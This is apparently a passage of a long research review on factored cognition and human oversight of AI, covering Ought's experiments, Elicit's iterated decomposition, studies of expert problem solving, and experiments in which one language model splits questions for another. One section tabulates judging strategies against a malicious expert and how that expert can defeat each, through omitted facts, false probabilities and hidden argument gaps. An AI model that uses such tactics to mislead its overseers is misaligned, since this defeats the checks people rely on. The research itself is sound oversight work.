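With a table or a manual, the case for safety depends on what Alice's team did beforehand. The team knows how such trees can fail, and has studied what people write after reading the manual. Competence also seems to depend on this earlier work. If Bob mostly applies rules, his splits will be about as good as the rules.

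Wei Dai pointed out that if Alice's team has to write the rules beforehand, it again has to notice and solve every critical problem in advance. Part of the appeal of Christiano's approach was that researchers wouldn't have to do this, because an AI system would learn to reason in ways people endorse.

Saunders partly agreed. He thought a manual was less demanding than a table because Bob can make up for some of its omissions. For example, he can understand a question with a typo, while a table has no entry for it unless someone added one. The people writing a table could add such entries automatically, along with a thousand questions that check whether an answer makes sense. But Saunders accepted that a low-bandwidth overseer sees too little to notice many mistakes.

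I think the comparison with translators supports Dai's view more than Saunders's. People learn to translate by practising on thousands of sentences, not from a manual alone, and they end up knowing things they can't write down. That is why Dai used translation as his example of expertise that a tree would lose. If Bob becomes good at splitting questions in the same way, Alice's team will have to watch what he does, because it can't predict his work by rereading the manual. Its case for safety will then depend on how good its tests are.

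### Seven sessions with Mosaic

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, the group answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants also discussed strategy, and Ought collected their ideas in a growing document that resembled a first draft of a manual for overseers.

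Someone working alone needs 5 to 10 minutes for one of these questions. With the tree, each question took at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought was still confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and a little more iteration. It didn't find out, because it moved on to a different kind of experiment in March 2019.

The sessions changed how Ought thought people should practise. It wanted mostly the same people to return each time so they could build expertise and improve their strategies together. It also stopped asking participants to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers, and let them do anything the app allowed.

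Ought also added "oracles", people with the full text and an unlimited budget, who answer the subquestions that a tree could obviously handle. This leaves the uncertain ones for everyone else. The aim was to get more evidence from each hour, but oracles would also suit a training course, since trainees could spend the hour on difficult splits.

None of this shows that people can learn to decompose questions well. The participants already knew the research, the set-up changed from week to week, and there was no comparison group. Stuhlmüller defended the small scale by saying that he wanted feedback on the design first, because it is easy to give a large group busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest.

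### One honest expert and one malicious one

In 2019 Ought turned to factored evaluation. It had found that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree, and it expected checking an answer to be easier, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one.

A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. An honest expert and a malicious one could read the whole review and offered different answers. Neither could invent quotations or lie about where they appeared.

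The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the two experts' replies and could also ask questions. A branch ended only when a judge chose without asking anything.

If every judge asks all six questions, two levels of the tree contain 6 + 36 = 42 questions, and three levels contain 258. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on a tree with 42 subquestions. After more than two months, the judge at the top still hadn't chosen an answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to contest a single branch and concede the rest. With three levels, that version needs at most 18 questions.

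Ought had set up the experiment as a game, hoping that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many depended on the exact rules or on features of Pitchfork reviews. Ought's own staff also found it hard to think of strategies that would work elsewhere. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, and that a background in probability and logic helped.

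It therefore decided that its staff would write the strategies and participants would carry them out. This puts into practice the approach of Saunders's manual, in which a small team designs the method and other people apply it.

Ought listed four strategies, and each has a weakness that a malicious expert could exploit:

| Strategy | What the judge asks for | What a malicious expert can do |
|---|---|---|
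| Claim Validation (Erol Can Akbaba) | Separate claims, with evidence for each and arguments about whose evidence is better | Make true claims and leave out the fact that matters most |
| Malicious Credences (Liam Donovan) | The probability that each answer is better, the parts most likely to mislead, and the most useful evidence | Give false probabilities |
| What procedure should I use? (Paul Christiano, William Saunders) | A method for choosing between the answers | Propose a reasonable-looking method that favours the wrong answer |
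| Factored Justification (Saunders) or Factored Explanation (Mati Roy) | A complete argument for each answer, in a standard format | Hide a gap or an error in a long argument |

Donovan's strategy needs some penalty for false probabilities. Prover-estimator debate later supplied one by scoring the probabilities. Asking for a procedure can leave the judge with a similar problem, because the experts may recommend different procedures and the judge then has to choose between them. The arguments about film reviews that Ought (2020) tested were close to Factored Justification, and the judges often overlooked missing evidence.

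That study was meant to be a step towards larger ones. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Dai later asked whether it was the final update. He thought the results were inconclusive and couldn't find reports of the further experiments Ought had talked about.

### Repairing one step at a time

Ought went on to build Elicit, an AI research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they improved it by repeating five steps:

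1. Split the task into a few steps that a language model can do.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already worked out the right answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Look through the record of each failure to find the step that went wrong.
5. Repair that step, for example by splitting it further or rewording its instructions, and return to step 2.

One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The original program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and asked a model to answer from it. It was wrong about 14 of 48 trials, and all 14 had used a placebo. In 10 of them, the program had found no evidence of a placebo. The main fault was therefore in choosing the paragraph, and better instructions for answering wouldn't have helped much.

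Reppert and colleagues added two methods and combined their results. One method copied how the team read papers, listing the groups of patients in the trial and checking whether any group had received a placebo. The other checked each paragraph for evidence of a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent.

The records showed, as the final score could not, that almost all of this gain came from reading every paragraph. The other method split the question in the way that looked most like expert reasoning, but it added almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that patients might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it labeled the case unclear.

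The other tasks improved too:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper describe? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial have? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

Some of these tests were very small. The rise from 25 to 65 percent means going from 5 correct descriptions out of 20 to 13. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94 percent of trials right on the first task, only two fewer than the elaborate program, but only 10 percent on the second.

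An overseer can locate a fault by correcting one step and measuring the change in accuracy. On the question about keeping to the treatment, Reppert and colleagues gave the original program the right paragraphs, and its accuracy rose from 53 to 77 percent. About half of its errors therefore came from choosing the wrong paragraphs, and the rest came from answering incorrectly even with the right text.

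Extra steps could also lower accuracy. At one stage the team added a step that reread all the chosen paragraphs together and discarded the unnecessary ones. This raised accuracy on listing experiments from 55 to 60 percent, but lowered it from 78 to 70 percent on listing groups and from 61 to 54 percent on keeping to the treatment.

These scores are dated, because most of the repairs helped a 2022 model make better use of a long paper, which current models find much less difficult. Reppert and colleagues expected that AI would eventually carry out the whole loop. Models now do part of it, routinely splitting tasks themselves, as Anthropic's agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But they can still split tasks badly. GPT-5-mini asked about gardening instead of deception, an error that anyone reading its subquestions would have spotted at once.

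The loop is in effect a way to write an overseer's manual. The team put what it learned into the program, where it stays even if the people leave. But the team always had correct answers to compare with, and nobody has those for a city's transit system.

### Teaching strategies to mathematics students

Long before Ought, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld tested whether students can learn general problem-solving strategies. *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) describes an experiment with seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley. Over two weeks, the students all worked on the same 20 problems for the same amount of time and saw the same solutions.

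Four of the seven participants, chosen at random, also received a list of five strategies and notes on where each solution used one. They practised one strategy per session, while the other three got the problems in mixed order. Everyone took a five-problem test before and after the training.

The three students without the list solved a total of five problems before the training and five afterwards. The four with the list went from four to 13. Each of these four improved by more than any of the other three, which would happen by chance one time in 35. However, the students with the list had more room to improve because they started lower on average, and two of them ended up solving the same number of problems as two of the students without it.

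The clearest gain was on induction, which for a problem involving a whole number n means working out the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looking for a pattern. The final test asked how many subsets a set of n elements has. The first few answers are 2, 4 and 8, which suggests 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved this problem. None of the other students tried small values of n, although they had seen four problems solved that way and could later recite some of them almost word for word.

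The list also included decomposition, called "subgoals". To test it, Schoenfeld asked for a proof that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by six. One good split is to show that the product is divisible by two and then by three. The results on this problem were inconclusive. Schoenfeld decided that his teaching had been inadequate, because "subgoals" is a convenient label for a whole class of different skills. He called it naive to have expected students to learn them from five practice problems.

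Students who knew a strategy didn't always use it. One had the list of strategies in front of her and knew how to simplify a problem by reducing the number of variables, but she started on complicated algebra instead. She changed her approach only at the five-minute warning, a reminder to stop, review her work and look over the list. Schoenfeld concluded that students have to learn when to use a strategy as well as how.

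The test problems closely resembled the practice problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar ones. Evidence from other classrooms is mixed. University students who studied worked examples in probability did well on a new problem with the same subgoals, but most did poorly when the subgoals came in a different order. In a German school, a class that practised problem-solving strategies in its regular lessons for a year and a half did significantly better on problems than a class that hadn't. But in a large international comparison, there was no link between teaching methods meant to deepen understanding and students' success with novel mathematics problems.

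Schoenfeld also taught a university course in problem solving and based a 1985 book on it. More than 25 years later, he called the course an existence proof. That description is fair, since a course can succeed when its inventor teaches it and still be hard for others to reproduce.

### An hour of training for forecasters

Research on forecasting provides much larger experiments. The Good Judgment Project won a series of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits its success to training, teamwork, teams made up of the best forecasters, and better methods of combining forecasts.

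To test the training, which took no more than an hour, the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive it or not. The volunteers then spent months predicting events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The project measured their accuracy with Brier scores, which are based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives every yes-or-no question a 50 percent chance scores 0.5.

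| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Each group had between 97 and 205 people, counting only those who attempted more than 30 questions. The gains are equivalent to about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot for an hour's work. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, a review of ways to improve judgement, singles out the experiment as especially compelling.

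The training transferred to new questions, since each year had 100 to 150 new ones on a range of political and economic topics. Experience without training didn't help. In the second year, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they did slightly worse than newcomers, with 0.36 against 0.33. Like Ought's players and Schoenfeld's control group, they practiced a lot without discovering better methods.

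People who did better on tests of reasoning and numeracy also made better forecasts, but after the first year there was no sign that they gained more or less from the training than others.

Little of the training was about decomposition. In the main version, people learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes of an event, and check that the probabilities of all its possible outcomes added up. This is closer to splitting a question, and it worked about equally well, but we can't tell from the experiment which instructions helped.

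In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principle they had used. Forecasts that relied on similar past events had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), far better than the rest. But people may have used that principle mainly on easy questions. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" scored very poorly, at 1.04, probably because people write post-mortems after they have been wrong.

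Forecasting courses now teach decomposition. The workshop material in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* includes breaking a problem into parts, as the physicist Enrico Fermi did to make rough estimates. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks "Fermi-izing" thirteenth of 15 factors, ordered by importance and by how sure we can be of them. The hour of training ranks seventh, just after intelligence and knowledge of the subject. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that people can quickly learn to reason better about uncertain questions, but weak evidence that they can learn to decompose them.

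### A training sequence for overseers

Nobody has tested a full course in decomposition. The findings above suggest one that a group of about ten people could try:

1. **Write a short manual that treats each kind of split separately.** Give each one a cue, such as "the answer is a number" for splitting by quantity. Schoenfeld's students could recognize an induction problem by its n, but "look for subgoals" gave them nothing so definite to look for.

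2. **Study worked examples that name the split and explain why it fits.** Most of the students who saw only the solutions failed to work out the strategies behind them.

3. **Practise on questions with known answers that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes.** Even these took the Mosaic groups over an hour. An oracle can answer the routine subquestions so that trainees make several difficult splits per session.

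4. **Interrupt trainees every five minutes and have them look at the manual.** Several of Schoenfeld's students needed the reminder to use what they knew. Later sessions can drop it, to see whether the habit lasts.

5. **Find the faulty step in every failed tree.** Replace one reply at a time with the correct one and see whether the final answer improves, as Reppert and colleagues did with the paragraphs. Then revise the manual, and keep the revision only if it also helps on questions that nobody used in writing it. The step that discarded paragraphs sounded sensible and still made two tasks worse.

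6. **Keep the group together, and introduce a malicious expert once its members work well with honest helpers.** Start with trees that have a single layer, as Ought planned to do after its two-month tree. Trainees can try the four strategies in turn and record how the malicious expert defeats each one.

7. **Compare the trainees with people who practised for just as long without the manual.** This takes more than one group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, each side needs about 64 people, and an improvement of 0.3 would take about 175. The test should include subjects that never came up in practice, because many of the tactics in Ought's game were suited only to music reviews.

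## Whether decomposition is a skill separate from domain knowledge

A course that trains overseers on a few subjects is much more useful if what they learn also works on other subjects. It would if decomposition were a separate skill rather than a by-product of knowing a field well. People have long had the same doubt about problem solving in general. In *Review of Problem-Solving Skills*, Baird (1983) asked whether any problem-solving skills cut across fields, or whether they are so embedded in particular fields that nobody can identify them elsewhere.

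If decomposition is a skill separate from domain knowledge, people who split questions well in one field should also do it well in a field they don't know. Replacing a tree's overseer with one who splits questions better, while keeping the same helpers, should also improve the tree's answers.

We can assess the form of someone's reasoning separately from its content. Suppose an experienced hospital planner has to find out whether fares would cover a tram line's running costs. The planner might define running costs, list them, ask about each one and then check the list for gaps. This is good form, and the planner may have learned it from hospital work, but hospital work doesn't teach content such as the fact that worn track belongs on the list.

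### How physicists and beginners sort problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

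The undergraduates and the PhD students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted the problems almost the same way when they repeated the task. But they used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, while most of the PhD students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem against 30 for the undergraduates.

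In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that mixed objects and physical laws, including two that were identical except for the question at the end. One beginner put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A professor who had already thought about how to solve the problems sorted all but one as the researchers intended. A fourth-year student was in between, grouping problems by law but then dividing those groups by the objects in the problems.

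How someone classifies a problem often determines how they decompose it, though the two tasks are different. Someone who recognizes an energy problem knows to ask how much energy there is at the start and at the end, while someone who sees only "a problem with a spring" has no such list of questions. In physics, then, the choice of subquestions seems to depend heavily on domain knowledge.

We can't tell from the experiment whether form transfers, because nobody sorted problems from another field. The PhD students also had both more knowledge and more practice at solving problems, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Even the basic contrast may be less sharp than it looks. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three classes, reusing some of the original problems, and their findings contrast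 with those of 1981.

### A political scientist and a chemist run Soviet farming

Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) tested people outside their field. They asked participants to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to increase production after several years of poor harvests. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe four groups of participants: political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialized in other regions, such as Latin America, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

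Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few general solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) reports that, in related work by Voss's group, experts who lacked knowledge of the topic still came up with more general subproblems than beginners did.

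The form of the reasoning carried over from Latin America to the Soviet Union, but much of the content didn't. Neither carried over for the chemists, who approached the problem the same way students did, even though they were trained researchers.

Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't support treating decomposition as a separate skill, because an overseer in the same position would still have to learn the field before splitting its questions.

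### Psychologists design a cola experiment

Schraagen's own study dealt more directly with splitting. It asked 19 participants to think aloud while designing a study of exactly what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, with Pepsi and a house brand for comparison. The participants read that the manufacturer wanted to know this because it had received complaints about the taste. They came from four groups: nine undergraduates, three graduate students, three psychologists with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments on other subjects, and four with the same experience in research on taste and the other senses.

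Schraagen divided the task into four steps: understand the problem, choose a type of experiment, fill in the details, and check the design against general principles, such as changing the order of the drinks from person to person. Both groups of experienced psychologists mostly moved between neighbouring steps, as an orderly designer would, while the undergraduates' moves looked no different from random ones.

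| Average per person | Undergraduates | Graduate students | Other psychologists | Taste researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Remarks on the problem before filling in a design | 2.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Times they imagined running the experiment and stopped to apply a principle | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how the psychologists from other areas made up for what they didn't know. One of them imagined a participant drinking two colas in a row and realized that the first might affect the taste of the second. The psychologist considered having the participant eat some bread, wait a minute, or drink something neutral in between, but left the choice open for lack of expertise in that area. The psychologist had found the right subquestion without being able to answer it, which is all an overseer has to do.

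However, the taste researchers also asked questions that didn't occur to the others. Two of them doubted that the complaints were about taste. The factory might have changed its ingredients or left detergent in the bottles, or Coca-Cola might have become too expensive. Most of these possibilities don't require a tasting experiment. Someone who decomposes "What do people taste?" well can still miss the question the manufacturer needed to ask.

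The outsiders' form of reasoning carried over to the cola problem, but the content of their proposals suffered. Schraagen's later article, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), reports that their solutions were considerably worse than those of people who knew the type of problem. Schunn and Anderson describe the outsiders' solutions as perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

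The graduate students had designed only three or four experiments each, yet they stopped to check their designs almost as often as psychologists with ten years' experience. But two of the three set out to measure how *good* Coca-Cola tastes, which wasn't the question. People may learn the form of the skill quite quickly, long before they can rely on it. This is tentative, because one unusual person can change the average of a group of three a lot.

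### Skill, knowledge or general ability?

Experienced researchers may simply be cleverer than students. Schunn and Anderson tried to rule this out in an experiment with four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates. Everyone had to find out why people remember things better when they spread out their studying. They received two possible explanations and a computer program that simulated a laboratory. In each simulated experiment, they could vary up to four of six conditions, such as the delay before the memory test, and see the results before designing the next one.

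Schunn and Anderson measured ten skills that should apply to most sciences and three that need knowledge of memory research. Memory researchers and other psychologists did equally well on the general skills, and both did far better than the undergraduates. On the three specialized skills, the memory researchers were far ahead and everyone else was about equal. For example, the memory researchers more often varied the type of memory test, because they knew that many results depend on it.

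The undergraduates with higher scores on a mathematics admissions test were only slightly better than the rest at the general skills. Schunn and Anderson conclude that the psychologists' advantage came from training and experience, not general reasoning ability.

One of their results makes this less convincing. All ten psychologists referred to the two explanations when they chose what to vary, as did 64 percent of the undergraduates with higher scores but only 6 percent of the other undergraduates. Of the skills on the list, keeping the main question in mind while choosing what to investigate is probably the most similar to decomposition, and it seems to depend a great deal on ability.

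The psychologists also shared a discipline, so the experiment shows transfer only between neighbouring subjects. Together with the chemists' results, this suggests that people learn how to handle a kind of task, such as designing an experiment or making policy, and can then handle it on topics they don't know. None of these studies found a skill at splitting questions of every kind. Schraagen thought some of the habits might apply more widely, since other researchers had seen software designers, architects and engineers use them too.

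All of this may understate what a skilled outsider could do in a tree, because Schraagen's participants worked alone. One of them was short of ideas for a third experiment and wanted to ask a colleague how they had studied people's perception of highways, which the participant thought was a very similar problem. An overseer can ask for that kind of help in a subquestion.

### When one model splits and another answers

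Researchers can come closer to separating decomposition skill from domain knowledge in language models than in people, because one model can write the subquestions while a different one answers them. Nobody can give another person a psychologist's habits of breaking down questions without also giving them the psychologist's knowledge.

Ought made an early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The questions came from the Complex Web Questions dataset. One asks which role in *Finding Nemo* went to the actress who had played Martha Alston. GPT-2 split each question into parts, a program sent the parts to Google, and the system combined the replies. It answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. On estimation questions like the one about the frog's cells, GPT-2's steps matched a person's 15 percent of the time.

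Neither figure is much evidence about skill at splitting questions. The 30 percent also depends on Google and on how well the system combined the replies, and Ought didn't report how another splitter would have done. The 15 percent comes from counting every departure from the human's split as a failure, though a question usually has more than one good split. Ought called the results weak evidence that training models to decompose questions might be promising. It postponed the cases in which a good split requires knowledge of the world.

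In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a splitter model wrote up to three subquestions, and an answerer model worked through them and then answered the original question. The researchers varied the two models separately, using GPT-3.5 as the large model and Vicuna, which they roughly estimated to be less than a tenth of the size, as the small one. They expected splitting to be easier to teach to a small model, because it should need general strategies, while answering needs a lot of knowledge.

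The experiments used school mathematics problems, questions about a passage of text, and questions made by joining two simpler ones, such as "When did the longest bridge in the world open?" In the table, "trained" means that Vicuna had learned from GPT-3.5's examples of that job. The scores are out of 100.

| Splitter | Answerer | Mathematics | Reading | Joined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
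| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The trained splitter did about as well as GPT-3.5, but the trained answerer did much worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting is easier to pass on than answering. The examples make this believable. For the question about the bridge, the untrained Vicuna generated a subquestion about the definition of "bridge", while the trained one generated subquestions about the bridge's name and then its opening date.

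But the splitter also had much less to learn. When GPT-3.5 did both jobs, replacing it with Vicuna as the splitter lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while replacing it as the answerer lowered them by 22 to 37. In mathematics, training improved the answerer by 21 points and the splitter by only 4. Splitting seems to have been easy to pass on partly because the untrained model was already nearly good enough at it.

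### Does a trained splitter transfer?

Wu and colleagues also trained splitters on one subject and tested them on another, this time using only examples that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. A splitter trained on reading scored 63.2 in mathematics, close to GPT-3.5's 65.1. They call this strong generalization.

The comparison with the untrained Vicuna is less flattering:

| Tested on | Untrained splitter | Trained on the other subject | Trained on the same subject |
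|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.9 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| Reading | 47.1 | 51.1 | 58.0 |

Practice on reading barely helped with mathematics. Practice on mathematics helped with reading, but only about a third as much as practice on reading itself. Training answerers on the other subject cut their scores to less than half of what they had been without any training. Splitting therefore transfers better than answering, which is a low standard, but most of the skill still didn't transfer.

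How much a better splitter helped also depended on who answered. In a further comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced the untrained splitter with a trained one for three different answerers:

| Answerer | Gain in mathematics | Gain in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The model in the middle gained most, plausibly because Vicuna made too many mistakes to benefit from good subquestions and GPT-4 was good enough to manage with poor ones. Vicuna did better on the reading and joined questions when it answered them directly than when it worked through GPT-3.5's subquestions. So how good a split is depends partly on what the helpers can do, and the overseer has to know that.

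The clearest sign that a model can get better at splitting questions while getting much worse at answering them comes from Wu and colleagues. When they tested a model trained to split questions on answering them, its mathematics score fell from 28 to 6, though it may just have learned to reply with questions.

These experiments still don't show that splitting a question requires no knowledge of its subject, because they mostly used questions whose wording shows how to split them. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Messi or Ronaldo is older, which anyone can see requires two ages. But someone splitting "Would fares cover the running costs?" would already have to know to ask about worn track, which the question doesn't mention. The experiments therefore leave out the harder cases that Ought had put off in 2019.

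### What a trained orchestrator's score leaves out

Wu and colleagues' models are several generations old. In newer systems, one model often divides up the work for many others, as in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where one agent led 999 others. We can't judge how well the leader divides up work from the team's success, because capable helpers might have succeeded under a mediocre leader.

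The same is true of a model trained to direct others or to call copies of itself. If its team's score rises, the model may have learned to split questions better, but it may also have learned the quirks of its helpers, when to try again, or more about the subject. To find out, researchers could save its subquestions and give them, along with an untrained model's subquestions, to helpers it has never worked with. If most of the improvement disappears with the new helpers, the model learned to manage a particular team.

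A splitter can also include part of the answer in a subquestion. For example, "What does it cost to move the pipes, which usually takes up a fifth of the budget?" contains a fact that the helper might not have known. When GPT-3.5's subquestions work better than Vicuna's, some of the difference may come from knowledge that GPT-3.5 put into them rather than from how it split the question.

GPT-5-mini's questions about gardening are a more recent example of a bad split. The model almost certainly had the knowledge that an AI system might deceive someone. Like the undergraduates who grouped the rotating-disc problems together, it went by the things the problem mentioned instead of what the problem was about.

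### A test that separates the two

Schunn and Anderson point out in *Acquiring Expertise in Science* that most comparisons of experts and beginners mix up skill at a task with knowledge of a subject. Schraagen proposed a training study that would teach students types of experiment and general strategy separately. A test of decomposition could use the same idea, but should also have different people split the questions and answer them.

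Suppose researchers ask transit planners and hospital planners to break down questions about both fields. Each planner knows only one of the two fields, so the result doesn't depend on one profession being cleverer. Half of each profession, chosen at random, takes a course in decomposition that uses examples from a third field, such as farming. The other half spends the same time practising on those examples without the course.

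Every participant's subquestions have to go to the same answerer. This could be a saved copy of one language model, which would get the same budget for each subquestion and not be told who wrote it. The results for GPT-4 and Vicuna suggest using a model of middling ability on these questions, since a very strong or very weak one could hide the differences between decompositions. Participants would write down in advance how to combine the answers, and someone else would follow their instructions. Otherwise a transit planner could notice an implausible total and repair a bad decomposition at the end.

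The questions need known answers, preferably from unpublished records that the model can't have memorized. Readers who don't know who wrote the subquestions should also mark any that give away part of the answer, so that the researchers can score each tree with and without those subquestions.

Here are three patterns that the results might show, with invented percentages of right answers:

| | Other field, no course | Other field, course | Own field, no course | Own field, course |
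|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skill | 40 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| Mostly knowledge | 40 | 41 | 65 | 66 |
| Skill that needs knowledge | 40 | 44 | 55 | 70 |

If decomposition is a skill separate from domain knowledge, the course would add 15 points in both fields. If it is mostly domain knowledge, the course would add almost nothing in either. If it is a skill that depends on domain knowledge, the course would add 15 points in a person's own field and only 4 in the other.

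Distinguishing the first pattern from the third takes many people because the researchers have to compare two gains rather than two scores. If each person worked in only one field, the researchers would need about 500 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the gains. If everyone worked in both fields, they would need about 130, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores in the two fields.

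The evidence so far best fits the third pattern. Schraagen's outsiders reasoned in an orderly way but still produced worse designs, and Wu and colleagues' splitters lost most of their gains on a new subject. The psychologist who wanted to ask about the highway study suggests one more experimental condition. On half of the questions, participants could ask the model two background questions before splitting anything. They might ask, "What do people usually forget when they estimate the running costs of a tram line?" If trained people then did almost as well in the unfamiliar field as in their own, the tree would need only two extra questions to reach the right answer despite an overseer's ignorance.

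## What companies and bureaucracies suggest about splitting problems

People in ordinary companies can ask their colleagues as many background questions as they like, and large projects still go wrong. John Wentworth, who saw Relay as evidence against factored cognition, thinks we can learn more from this experience than from any small experiment. He argued this in 2022 in what he called an uncharitable rant, and warned readers that his considered views were usually kinder.

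### Why good splits are scarce

Anyone who could reliably divide new problems into independent pieces could make a lot of money. Companies pay very well for good coordinators but still coordinate badly, so Wentworth concludes that the skill is scarce. He accepts that some problems divide well, since assembly lines split up manufacturing and competitive markets split production among many firms. But he thinks people rarely find a good split for a problem that nobody has split before.

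A tree has to split every subproblem at every level. Wentworth argues that a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial could spoil the final answer, so examples of successful splits don't show that a whole tree will work.

Wentworth expects a business owner who knows law to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because neither of the pair knows both the law and what the business needs. Similarly, he had seen product designers do far better work if they could also write code. He used these examples to predict the results of "sandwiching", a kind of experiment proposed by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which people without expert knowledge try to do as well as an expert by working with a language model that has that knowledge.

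These are one person's impressions. Iterated amplification also only needs the pair to do better than the owner would alone, which is presumably why people hire lawyers. The loss matters more if it happens at every level. If each handover preserved 90 percent of what the person above wanted, less than half would remain after seven.

### What the person at the top can't delegate

Someone who knows no law may not be able to tell a good lawyer from a merely prestigious one. Hiring an adviser to choose the lawyer doesn't help, because the client then has to judge the adviser. Wentworth thinks no amount of delegation solves this problem. Similarly, he says that if the question at the top of the tree doesn't convey what the overseer wants, nobody further down can correct it.

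Getting reliable work out of a giant bureaucracy, even on simple tasks, is a rare skill. Wentworth noticed that when someone points out a flaw in HCH, its defenders often reply that the people in the tree can just do whatever would avoid it. He wanted a full list of what those people would have to do, which would amount to an overseer's manual.

One reader replied that HCH could start with a hand-picked team instead of one ordinary person. The team could pass the whole question to many groups that try different approaches and criticize one another, and nearly all the work could go into catching mistakes. Wentworth answered that the team would get no useful feedback, because watching the tree work won't reveal an important question the team has overlooked. He is right about questions that nobody in the tree would notice, but separate groups often notice different things, and the reader's arrangement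 lets them report what they notice.

Wentworth also cited Relay, though his account differs from the published one. He remembered turns of about five minutes but said he wasn't sure; Goldhaber and Evans give ten. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore it and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If that is right, the few solved puzzles are even weaker evidence for splitting than they look, but the results also depended heavily on who was playing.

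### Design work and overlapping knowledge

An engineer who replied to Wentworth described a related problem. Ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but in the engineer's experience they manage it only by constantly explaining things to one another, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. The engineer expected the project to collapse with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

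The engineer had often worked on a project's algorithms, laser specifications and user requirements all at once, without being especially good at any of them. The engineer did this because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem may be to realize that users don't need quite what everyone had assumed.

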